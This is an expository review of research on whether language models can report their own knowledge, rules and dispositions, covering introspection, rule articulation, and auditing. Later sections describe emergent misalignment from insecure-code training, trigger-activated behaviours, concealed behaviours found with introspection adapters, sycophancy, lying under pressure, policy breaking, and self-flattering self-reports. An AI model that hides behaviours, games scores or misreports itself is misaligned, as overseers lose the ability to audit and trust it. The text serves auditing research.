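A correct answer to a question about grammar does not show that a model consulted whatever guides its own predictions. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models, with up to 405 billion weights, on pairs of sentences. One test used the models' predictions and the other used their answers to questions. The models did well on both tests, but the two results often differed for individual pairs more than their overall scores would suggest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. For example, if a model got 90% of pairs right on each test, the tests would agree on 82% of pairs by chance,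 and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that to only about 86%.

Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. Two models trained on similar text will have similar probabilities, so one model's answers may predict the other's probabilities even if neither model can introspect. The most useful comparisons were therefore between nearly identical models, such as copies of OLMo that started training from different random weights.

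A model's own probabilities predicted its answers no better than a similar model's probabilities did. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. This held even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where a model could not do well on both tests just by knowing the right answer.

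This null result could hide a real advantage, because a model that consulted its own probabilities would match those of a nearly identical model almost as well. Comparisons between less similar models should have revealed that advantage, but after adjusting for similarity, Song and colleagues found that models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. *Looking Inward* (2024) had reported that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after being trained to do so, and they had no such advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them.

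For an auditor, this means a correct answer may have nothing to do with the knowledge behind a model's predictions. Suppose a model trained on haggling correctly answers that people favour round numbers. It may have learned this from a marketing textbook, while its predictions rely on something else that it cannot state.

Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when tested on the probabilities they assigned to sentences, while larger models did better when asked about grammar directly. Larger models are probably better at handling questions. A direct question also lets a model ignore how unusual a sentence's message is, which affects the probability it assigns to the sentence. A model's answers can therefore show more knowledge of grammar than its probabilities do.

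### Whatever a program can work out

The definition of implicit knowledge in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, as whatever a program can work out from a model's probabilities, has a counterpart. Explicit knowledge is whatever the model can reliably answer by generating text, again within a fixed budget of computation. A program has more options than that. For example, it can estimate whether the model treats a statement *s* as true by calculating

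Δ(*s*) = log *P*(*s* | "The following statement is true:") − log *P*(*s* | "The following statement is false:")

and answering "true" if the result is positive. This works even for a model that nobody has trained to answer questions. A program can also test several candidate explanations of an event to see which makes a description of it most probable, or search for a short text that makes a longer one probable and use it as a summary.

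In the invented example, the sentence about the keys had a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion. Someone who could only watch the model write would have to collect about 20 trillion samples to expect to see the sentence once, and many more to estimate its probability. A program with access to the model's probabilities can read the figure immediately.

The definition is too generous, though, because it does not limit how much of the work the program may do. A program can do long division without using the model, so every model would count as implicitly knowing long division. A researcher could avoid this by running the same program with an untrained model and crediting the trained one only with the improvement. But the program might still supply the reasoning while the model supplies the data. For example, a linguist's program might compare the probabilities a model gives to thousands of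 sentences and derive a rule of grammatical agreement from them. The rule would fit the model's predictions, but by Davies's conditions the model has the rule only if a common cause inside the model produces those predictions.

An auditor may still want to use the generous definition if she is worried about what others could extract from a system, for example with the program that tries out opening prices on a haggling model. But she should say which program she used, and she should not describe all of its output as the model's knowledge.

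### Stating a concept and misapplying it

Writing an answer is one way of using a model's probabilities, so under the definition all explicit knowledge is also implicit. But a model can state something correctly and still fail to use it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues studied this failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

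"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise examples, write them or edit them. When the models had defined a concept correctly, their "potemkin rate" for recognising examples was 0.55. This rate is an error rate scaled so that 1 is the result of guessing. If guessing would be right half the time, 0.55 means that about 28% of the answers were wrong, not 55%.

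Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people who can define a concept rarely misapply it in such ways. A model may be like the chess player in Ryle's story who recites every maxim and still plays stupidly. Definitions are common in its training text, and it can reproduce one without being able to apply it. But task demands can also make a model fail to apply a concept it can define. Writing a haiku requires counting syllables, and a model that reads text as tokens may count them badly even if it understands what a haiku is.

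*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, found a similar gap in reasoning about other people's minds. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. Models nearly always answered correctly that Mary does not know about the mould. But when GPT-4o had to predict what characters would do next, such as whether Mary would pay for the crisps or report the mould, it was right only 49.5% of the time. When asked whether a character's behaviour was reasonable, it was right only 15.3% of the time, far below chance, which suggests that it consistently judged people by facts they did not know.

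Reminding GPT-4o of its answer about what the character knew, and prompting it to reason about that knowledge, raised its accuracy to 93.5% on predictions and 94.7% on judgements. It could evidently infer what Mary knew, but often didn't use that inference unless prompted. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be quite different for current models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, already did considerably better than GPT-4o on the *SimpleToM* predictions.

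An auditor who relies on asking a system questions can therefore also overestimate it. If the system describes people well but predicts their behavior badly, a good answer about psychology would make it seem better at anticipating people than it is, at least until a better prompt improved its predictions.

### One store of knowledge or two

Song and colleagues conclude that what models say about grammar is dissociated from what they use to produce sentences. Models might have two stores of knowledge, one for predicting and one for answering. This seems to be supported by the fact that they sometimes do better at predicting and sometimes at answering. With a single store, one might expect them to always do better on the easier test.

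But a single store could produce both gaps, because unusual messages distort sentence probabilities and confusing questions distort answers. The same model could then do better on probabilities for some pairs and on questions for others, even though both tests drew on the same knowledge of agreement. The gaps described here also mostly come from different models and subjects. If a small model fails questions about grammar and a larger one misapplies a rhyme scheme, that does not show that either has two stores.

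Models may still have separate stores of knowledge for predicting and for answering, and the weak correlations Song and colleagues found are what one would expect if they do. A better test would change one ability and check whether the other changes too. Researchers could train a model on text in which verbs agree with the nearest noun, until it predicts "The keys to the cabinet is", and then ask it whether "is" or "are" is better English in that sentence. If its answers also changed, its predictions and answers would probably share a cause. If it still chose "are" when asked, at least part of what it uses to answer would be separate from what it uses to predict.

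## Whether models can state rules they were trained to follow

Grammar is awkward for testing what a model can report, because linguists still disagree about some of the rules and a model can answer questions about the others from textbooks in its training data. In a cleaner experiment, researchers choose a rule, train a model to follow it, check that it does, and then ask it what the rule is. They know the correct answer, and if they invented the rule, the model can't have read about it. They can also ask a copy of the model that didn't get this training, to find out how often a model would guess the rule anyway.

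It is hard to check whether a model can state a rule it was trained to follow because the model, like Reber's participants, may do well by following a different rule from the one the researchers intended.

### Strings with a lizard in them

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a test called ArticulateRules, built from 29 kinds of rule. One rule is that the string contains the word "lizard". A model sees five-word strings, each labelled True or False. It then has to label a new string, choose the rule from two options, or state the rule in its own words.

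Ordinary strings don't show exactly where a rule applies, for example whether a rule about the word "lizard" also covers "LIZARD". To test this more precisely, Sherburn and colleagues devised 15 ways to alter a string, such as misspelling the key word, translating it or putting a space in the middle of it. A model that relies on a rough substitute for the rule will probably get some of the altered strings wrong.

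In Sherburn and colleagues' first experiment, the models had no special training, only 64 labelled examples in the prompt. On the three rules that each model applied best, GPT-3 labelled 90% of the altered strings correctly and GPT-4 labelled 93%, but GPT-3 stated the rule only 7% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4. When asked to pick the rule from two options, GPT-4 was always right, while GPT-3 did no better than chance.

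They then fine-tuned GPT-3, first on 300 ordinary problems and then on 500 with altered strings. Afterwards, it labelled more than 90% of both kinds correctly for ten rules. When they asked it to state those rules, it failed all 200 times, even though the prompt still contained 32 labelled examples to infer them from.

In multiple choice, the fine-tuned model beat chance on about half of the ten rules. Sherburn and colleagues then trained it on correct explanations of some rules and tested it on others. It now beat chance on nine of the ten in multiple choice, but it still never stated seven of them in its own words, and it stated only one more than 15% of the time. The model may have had some knowledge that it could use to choose an option but not to write out the rule. It may also have picked whichever option looked more like the strings, which takes no knowledge of the rule. Ten rules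 gave it little variety to learn from, so the failure doesn't show that training on explanations can't work.

Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by June 2023. GPT-3 scored zero, but that result is now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, GPT-4 did far better when given examples in the prompt.

### Repetitions with newer models

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, on a harder version of the task. Each object had seven or eight attributes, each of which was low, medium or high. A rule might be "attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is not low". The prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled objects, enough to rule out every other rule of the same general form.

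The models labelled 67% to 83% of new objects correctly. The rules they stated gave the right label only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They listed nearly every attribute as relevant, although at most four ever were. Liu and colleagues call this over-specification, but perhaps the models had no short rule to state. A model that labels a new object like the examples it most resembles would use all the attributes, and it could easily be right three times out of four.

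*Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that models given a few points of an unknown function often predicted further values more reliably than they described its overall shape. A model can predict a value from the nearest points without estimating the curve's overall shape.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with only 7 billion weights, and the results were much better:

| Training | New objects labelled correctly | Rules stated correctly |
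|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and labelling objects | 98% | 97% |

The improvement carried over to rules that combined attributes in ways the training had not covered. So a fixed limit on what language models can put into words does not explain why much larger models failed. The middle row shows the reverse of tacit knowledge, since the model could state almost every rule but labelled objects at chance. However, it may just have stopped answering with a label.

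*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, on a text game in which the player has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon. A hidden rule links the weapon to the guardian's class and role, and the player can work out this rule from accounts of earlier fights. People beat the strongest model by 13% on a score for winning in few attempts and by 30% on describing the rule, though only seven people took part.

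Models that described the rules better also tended to play better, but some played fairly well while describing the rules almost entirely wrongly. In one of the tasks, these models probably copied weapons from the earlier accounts, since their success rose and fell with how often a weapon picked at random from those accounts would have been right. If so, they were not following a hidden rule that they failed to describe.

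In all these tests the examples were in the prompt. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd instead trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to follow rules, then asked them about the rules. One task used a table that gave a number for each Greek letter and another that gave a colour for each number. The model received two letters and had to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and answer with the colour for the result. The instructions never mentioned subtraction. Another task was an invented board game in which a piece could capture only from certain squares.

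The models learned the tasks but generally could not explain them, and they often made up false rules. Letting them reason in words while they learned the board game did not help. Sorting numbers was the only exception, but a weak one because increasing order is the first rule anybody would guess. Correct answers also need to be compared with those of the untrained copy. In a version of the table task with addition, the trained model often stated correctly that it added the numbers, but it had guessed addition about as often before training.

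These failures have other possible causes. The models learned narrowly. One trained to sort lists did notably worse when it had to insert a new number into a sorted list, so it may not have had a general rule about order. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to say anything coherent about chess, so they might have failed to explain a move even if they had the relevant knowledge. And none of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what the strongest current models could report after similar training.

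### Naming a hidden city

Some fine-tuned models state what they have learned, even with no examples in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their distance and direction from other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Three distances are usually enough to locate a point on a globe, but each training example gave at most one, and none gave the city's real name or country.

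When Treutlein and colleagues asked which city "City 50337" was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had learned to answer questions about typical food, giving the right dish a probability of 57% when the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

| What the model practised | What it then had to state | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
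| Distances and directions from a coded city | The city's name | Right 56% of the time |
| Outputs of 19 coded functions | Each function, as computer code | Right for most simple functions, weak on more complex ones such as a multiplication followed by an addition |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |
| Outputs of two functions without any names | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
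| Flips of a biased coin | The coin's bias | Poor, but in the right direction |

To rule out lucky guesses, Treutlein and colleagues usually compared a model's answer about one code name with its answers about the others. A model that tended to answer "x + 14" regardless of the question would not score higher for it on this measure.

In the coin experiments too, someone who read only the written answers would have missed most of the evidence that models had learned a coin's bias. Models trained on a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads did not reliably say "0.8", but they gave that answer a higher probability than models trained on a 0.7 coin did. By comparing these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases.

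GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city, coin and hidden-value tasks when up to 200 of the same examples were in the prompt instead of in its training data. It therefore probably worked out the answers gradually during training rather than when it was asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

### What the training changes

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied how this works inside a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They trained it by adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. When they put an adapter in a single layer, it shifted the layer's output in nearly the same direction whatever the text was.

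They then tried an even simpler change. If *h* is the output of part of a layer at the code name, they replaced it with

*h*′ = *h* + *v*,

where *v* is one vector that training adjusts until the model predicts the distances or function values well. This was enough for the model to identify the function or the city about as well as it did with an adapter, and sometimes better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo or "multiply by three and add two", in a form that many of its abilities draw on, and that training only has to connect the code name to that representation. The model can then name the city for the same reason it can estimate the distances. If they are right, this is close to what Davies asked for, since one inner cause produces both the predictions and the statement. The vector is hard to recognise, because it usually pointed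 in quite a different direction from the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activity for the real name and for the code name.

This may also explain why Ryd's models could not state the rules of an invented board game, for which they had no existing concept. It explains the table task less well, because the models apparently could not report subtraction, which is as familiar a concept as Tokyo. But subtraction was one step in a longer procedure in that task, and a single added vector may not capture the whole procedure.

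The choice of which weights to train can matter as much as the data. Gemma could hardly identify the functions or cities when it was trained with adapters in every layer. When it was trained on the same data with an adapter in one suitable early layer, it identified the function reliably. Wang and colleagues think the larger set of adapters overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples too specifically. A researcher who had tried only adapters in every layer would have concluded that the model could not report what it had learned.

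The same process may also produce false statements. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on five models that fine-tuning links concepts that occur together, whether or not they are related. A model that correctly names a hidden city could then be just as confident about a "fact" that only happened to appear with the city in training.

### Recipes without garlic

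In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes that the original model had written for 900 dishes, after a program replaced the banned ingredients (garlic became asafoetida, for example). Another version learned from a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that its recipe left out. Neither version was given the ban in words.

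Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes:

| | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what it would use, leaves out all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Asked what a chef would use, names at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Asked what a chef would use that it would avoid, number named out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Told that it was trained to avoid some ingredients, names at least one | 65% | 19% | 19% |

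Agarwal concludes that training removed some of the model's ability to report its constraints, but the model had no such constraint before training. It used at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of its lists then, so its score of 0.48 came from guesses that happened to match the banned list. Agarwal also trained a version that was rewarded for avoiding the five ingredients when it spoke for itself and for including them when it described a chef. This version included them almost everywhere, so it followed no ban, yet it had the highest score of all on the third question, 0.76.

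The score therefore mostly measures how readily a model writes the names of these ingredients, and the second row shows how training changed that. The models learned a broader rule than "don't cook with garlic", closer to "don't write 'garlic' when the subject is food". They can then list the banned ingredients only by breaking the rule. An auditor could get around this by numbering 20 common ingredients and asking for the numbers of those the model avoids, or by asking about "the bulb that keeps vampires away".

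The first question gets around the problem in another way, by asking what ingredients the models would use. An auditor who asks it about a hundred dishes will notice that garlic almost never comes up. The trained models left all five ingredients out of about 90% of these lists, and when given an ordinary request for a recipe, they left them out 94% to 96% of the time. An auditor could therefore have found the ban with this question, though she would have missed it if she had asked only what the models avoid. But listing ingredients is close to writing a recipe, so the models may be repeating the trained behaviour in these answers rather than describing it.

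Agarwal also measured how well this question predicts what a model will do. For each dish and ingredient, the answer matched the model's recipe 87.8% of the time. Guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient, regardless of the dish, was right 77.4% of the time. A probe that read the model's internal activity before it began to write was less accurate than asking the model, reaching 83.8% at best.

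These three figures may not describe the trained models. In the same data, garlic is missing from only 19% of the recipes, but a model that keeps 90% of its recipes free of all five ingredients must leave garlic out of at least 90% of them. For such a model, always guessing "avoided" would be right more than 87.8% of the time. The data may have come from the original model, but Agarwal does not specify. Agarwal does point out that the probe's advantage over the base rates came entirely from soy sauce and sugar, and that the probe could have gained it by recognising the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish, for example, contains no soy sauce even without a ban.

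Agarwal also tried adding 20 examples to the imitation training. In each, the model answered a question about its ban by naming all five ingredients. Afterwards the model still named an average of 0.16 ingredients, although its score on the fourth question rose from 19% to 43%. Twenty examples may be too few against 900 recipes that never mention the ingredients.

The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters, five ingredients and one wording of each question. The adapters were small and changed only part of the attention mechanism, and Gemma's results show that the choice of adapter can determine whether a model can name what it learned. A larger model, or one trained on a ban that applied only to its own cooking, might well list the ingredients when asked.

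### When a model follows a different rule

Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model which labels every string correctly might be following the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" rather than "contains the word 'lizard'". No test would include "zyrpluk", an invented word, so both rules would produce the same labels. Quine's two grammars raise the same problem. The "zyrpluk" rule is of little practical concern, but more ordinary substitutes are common.

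To check whether GPT-3 had learned the intended rules, Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of altered string out of its training and then tested it on that kind. It reached 90% accuracy on only three of the ten rules when the omitted strings had added formatting marks, and on six when they had extra spaces. For the remaining rules, GPT-3 had learned something close to the intended rule that gave different answers on the kind of string left out of training.

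Suppose the intended rule and a substitute agree on 95% of strings. A model that follows the substitute perfectly will score 95% on a test of the intended rule, and a random sample of 100 strings will contain only about five that could reveal the difference. If the model then states the substitute, a researcher who marks its answer against the intended rule will record a failure, even though the model has described its behaviour exactly. A better test uses 100 strings on which the two rules disagree, so that a model scores 100% if it follows the intended rule and 0% if it follows the substitute. Sherburn and colleagues counted a different rule as correct if it described the model's labels on a wide range of strings, so GPT-3's score of zero did not come from marking against the intended rule alone.

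*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models learn logical rules about as well as people do. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before it labelled new objects. According to The Debrief, a science news site, its labels fitted its stated rules 96.3% of the time on the simpler kind of problem, but it recovered the intended rule only 44.1% of the time. The 96.3% may only show that GPT-4 followed the rule it had just written down. Having one copy of the model state the rule and a separate copy label the objects would avoid this problem.

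Models do not always apply a rule as the prompt states it. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), models received a prompt to classify a medical note as urgent if it mentioned a code word. Models with at least 3 billion weights usually did so. But when the code word was "velvet" and the note contained "velvetwood", they made the right decision only 28% to 31% of the time, apparently because they reacted to the letters rather than the word. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a procedure for checking whether all the numbers in a list are positive: read from left to right and change the answer to "false" at the first exception. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. In both cases, the models could have quoted the rule from the prompt, but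 they did not reliably follow it.

A stronger model can also state a rule that its own behaviour contradicts. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked models how much of an object must be red before they would call it red, and compared their answers with the colours they gave to pictures. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated that red covered 10% to 15% of the object and then stated a threshold of 75%. The models often gave objects a colour when coverage was far below their stated thresholds, so the mismatches were not just misjudged borderline cases. Nobody had trained the models to use a particular threshold, so their answers cannot be checked against an intended rule. But an auditor who relied on the stated thresholds would expect the models to call far fewer things red than they do.

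## Whether models can describe their own dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as gambling whenever there is money to win. Auditors often care more about dispositions than about exact rules. They may want to know how often a model lies under pressure or gives up a correct answer because a user objects. Asking the model takes much less work than testing it in every such situation.

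When researchers train a new tendency into a model and ask the model about it, the model often describes it correctly. Models do badly when other researchers ask about tendencies they already had, so the two lines of research seem to disagree.

### Macbeth buys a condo

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini a set of arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 agents who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The agent chose the option with the higher

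score = Σ (weight × value of the attribute),

with all values on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 20 and ceiling height a weight of −80, and two condos are otherwise alike. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 18 − 64 = −46, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.3 scores 8 − 24 = −16. Macbeth takes the second, which is smaller and has lower ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights the agents gave to each attribute. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the models' own weights. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily each attribute counted.

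| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense about condos was almost no help, as expected with random weights, so the trained models must have learned something they could report. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The highest correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

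Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, that is, consult their own internal workings. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models a fact about Macbeth, much as GPT-3.5 learned which city a code name stood for. The models could then report his preferences about ceilings without knowing anything about themselves.

### One direction in one layer

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces such reports. One candidate was a rank-1 adapter. Normally, part of a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. A rank-1 adapter leaves *W* alone and adds a second term, so that, apart from a scaling constant, the output is

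*h* = *Wx* + (*a*·*x*)*b*,

where *a* and *b* are vectors that training adjusts. Since *a*·*x* is a single number, the adapter can only push the output along one direction, *b*, by an amount that depends on the text. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

A steering vector is even simpler. It is a fixed vector that researchers add to a layer's output, like the one that let Gemma name a hidden city.

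Bozoukov and colleagues trained models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model must get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. For the rank-1 adapter, it uses the best single layer.

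| | Risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

As with the hidden city, a single push may explain both the behaviour and the report. A model pushed towards the concept of risk is more likely to choose a gamble and to say "risk" when asked what it prefers. Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in Gemma. They extracted a vector from a model trained to play safe, and the top ten words it made more likely included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce".

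If this is right, the model's self-report is useful to an auditor even if the model never examines itself. But the same influence might make the model say "risk" when asked what its user prefers, so a correct answer about itself may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. Asking the model about other people as well would help to show whether its answers are specific to itself.

The training did not seem to give models a general ability to describe themselves. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied vectors from the risk task to a model answering questions about its code, at most 22% of its answers counted as correct self-descriptions. With the tasks reversed, the figure was about 11%.

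### Models that call themselves harmful

Training on a narrow task can make a model harmful much more generally, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

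At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and had the models rate themselves in four formats. In one format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful". On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models scored close to 0 on both measures. The averages then changed as follows:

| | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
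|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But retraining on correct answers (second row) cut the self-ratings by more than three quarters and measured harmfulness by only about two fifths. The gap came mainly from the two smaller sizes. An auditor who relied on those models' self-ratings would have thought the retraining worked much better than it did.

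The trivia result has another possible explanation. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer when it is asked whether it is harmful or harmless. It might call harmless objects harmful too. This cannot explain why self-ratings also rose in the models trained on insecure code. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful without any introspection.

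### When the behaviour depends on a trigger

Some trained behaviours appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and avoid them otherwise. The trained model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it answered questions about the rule worse than the original model did.

A question such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" does not contain the trigger, so it may not activate whatever produces the behaviour. Training as an assistant has also taught the model a stock answer, such as "I am helpful and harmless". Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, propose that the model gives this answer instead of reporting the behaviour.

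Wang and colleagues were surprised that a steering vector could produce the triggered behaviour, because they added it whether or not the trigger was present. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector makes the model attend to the trigger if it is present. When they restored the original model's attention patterns, the trigger stopped working. A vector that only has this effect should not make the word "risk" more likely in a self-description.

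Researchers can train models to report such behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models not used in its training. In a test with 56 models that had learned to conceal a behaviour, an AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next best tool.

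In a separate test on Qwen3 models, copies without an adapter described their behaviours less than 10% of the time, whatever their size. With an adapter, the rate rose from 38% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest. The models in Bozoukov's experiments did much better despite having no adapter, perhaps because a question like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" indicates what kind of tendency to report. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has to ask more open questions.

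Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model, which requires the data used to fine-tune that model. They record the model's internal activity on that data and on ordinary prompts, and take the average difference as a direction that represents the behaviour. Then they train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also keeps the answers in coherent English, because a model that has learned to switch to French might otherwise answer in French instead of mentioning the habit.

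The tests used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, including one with no hidden behaviour. For an average of 66% of questions, at least one of five answers described the target behaviour, compared with 39% for Shenoy's adapter. The share of answers that falsely reported some other behaviour fell from 59% to 29%, although independent raters found a smaller improvement.

These reports could simply reflect the fine-tuning data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the procedure at five points while a model was learning to answer in French after a trigger. They got a correct report on at most 8% of questions before the model had learned to do this reliably, and on more than half afterwards, although the data had not changed. The models' reports often contained the right behaviour but a made-up trigger, such as switching to French when a user greets the model in Spanish.

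### Asking models about the tendencies they already have

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied tendencies that models already had, not ones trained into them for an experiment. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking policy. They tested six small and medium-sized models, as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

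One evaluation measured sycophancy, here meaning how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when a user insists on another. Blandfort and Pawar measured this rate for each exam subject and asked the model to predict it: in how many situations out of 100 would it change its answer? They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects. The other evaluations worked in a similar way, and the average correlations were:

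| What Blandfort and Pawar used as the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
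| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

On its own, the 0.24 does not show that models have even modest self-knowledge. If every model gives way more often on law than on arithmetic, a model that correctly predicts this about itself may know only that law questions are harder to be sure about. Asking models about AI agents in general tests for this. They did at least as well on that question, scoring 0.28, and the difference was within the margin of error.

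The comparison with other models' answers is slightly unfair, because averaging several models' answers removes some random error. A better comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of each other model. The average correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so a model's answers matched its own behaviour hardly any better than they matched other models' behaviour.

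A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in each model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, since models find the same subjects hard. There was almost nothing about itself for a model to know. For breaking the airline's policy it was about 0.97, yet self-reports from a description had a correlation of just 0.01 with behaviour. Showing the models the start of each case raised this to 0.11, but it is hard to forecast a long conversation from its opening.

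There were small exceptions for demographic bias and sycophancy, where answers based on the exact items added some information beyond the other models' average behaviour, with partial correlations of 0.15 and 0.21. This could be self-knowledge, or it could come from noticing something about the items that the other models' behaviour did not reflect.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for self-reports was 0.02 higher in the three largest models than in the smaller ones, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a real improvement is still possible.

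### Why first-person answers flatter

Asking a model about itself changed its answers, usually in its favour. On average, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The gap was nine points when they could see the exact items. They also rated their own accuracy on exam questions slightly higher.

When asked "Would you do this?", a model may state a policy ("I would not") and put the rate at exactly zero, but it seems to estimate a frequency when the same question is about a typical assistant. This difference grew when the question made the behaviour sound worse. In one evaluation, models could earn more exam points by choosing an answer they believed was wrong. After a fuller description made this explicit, the average rate a small Gemini model predicted for itself fell from 75% to zero.

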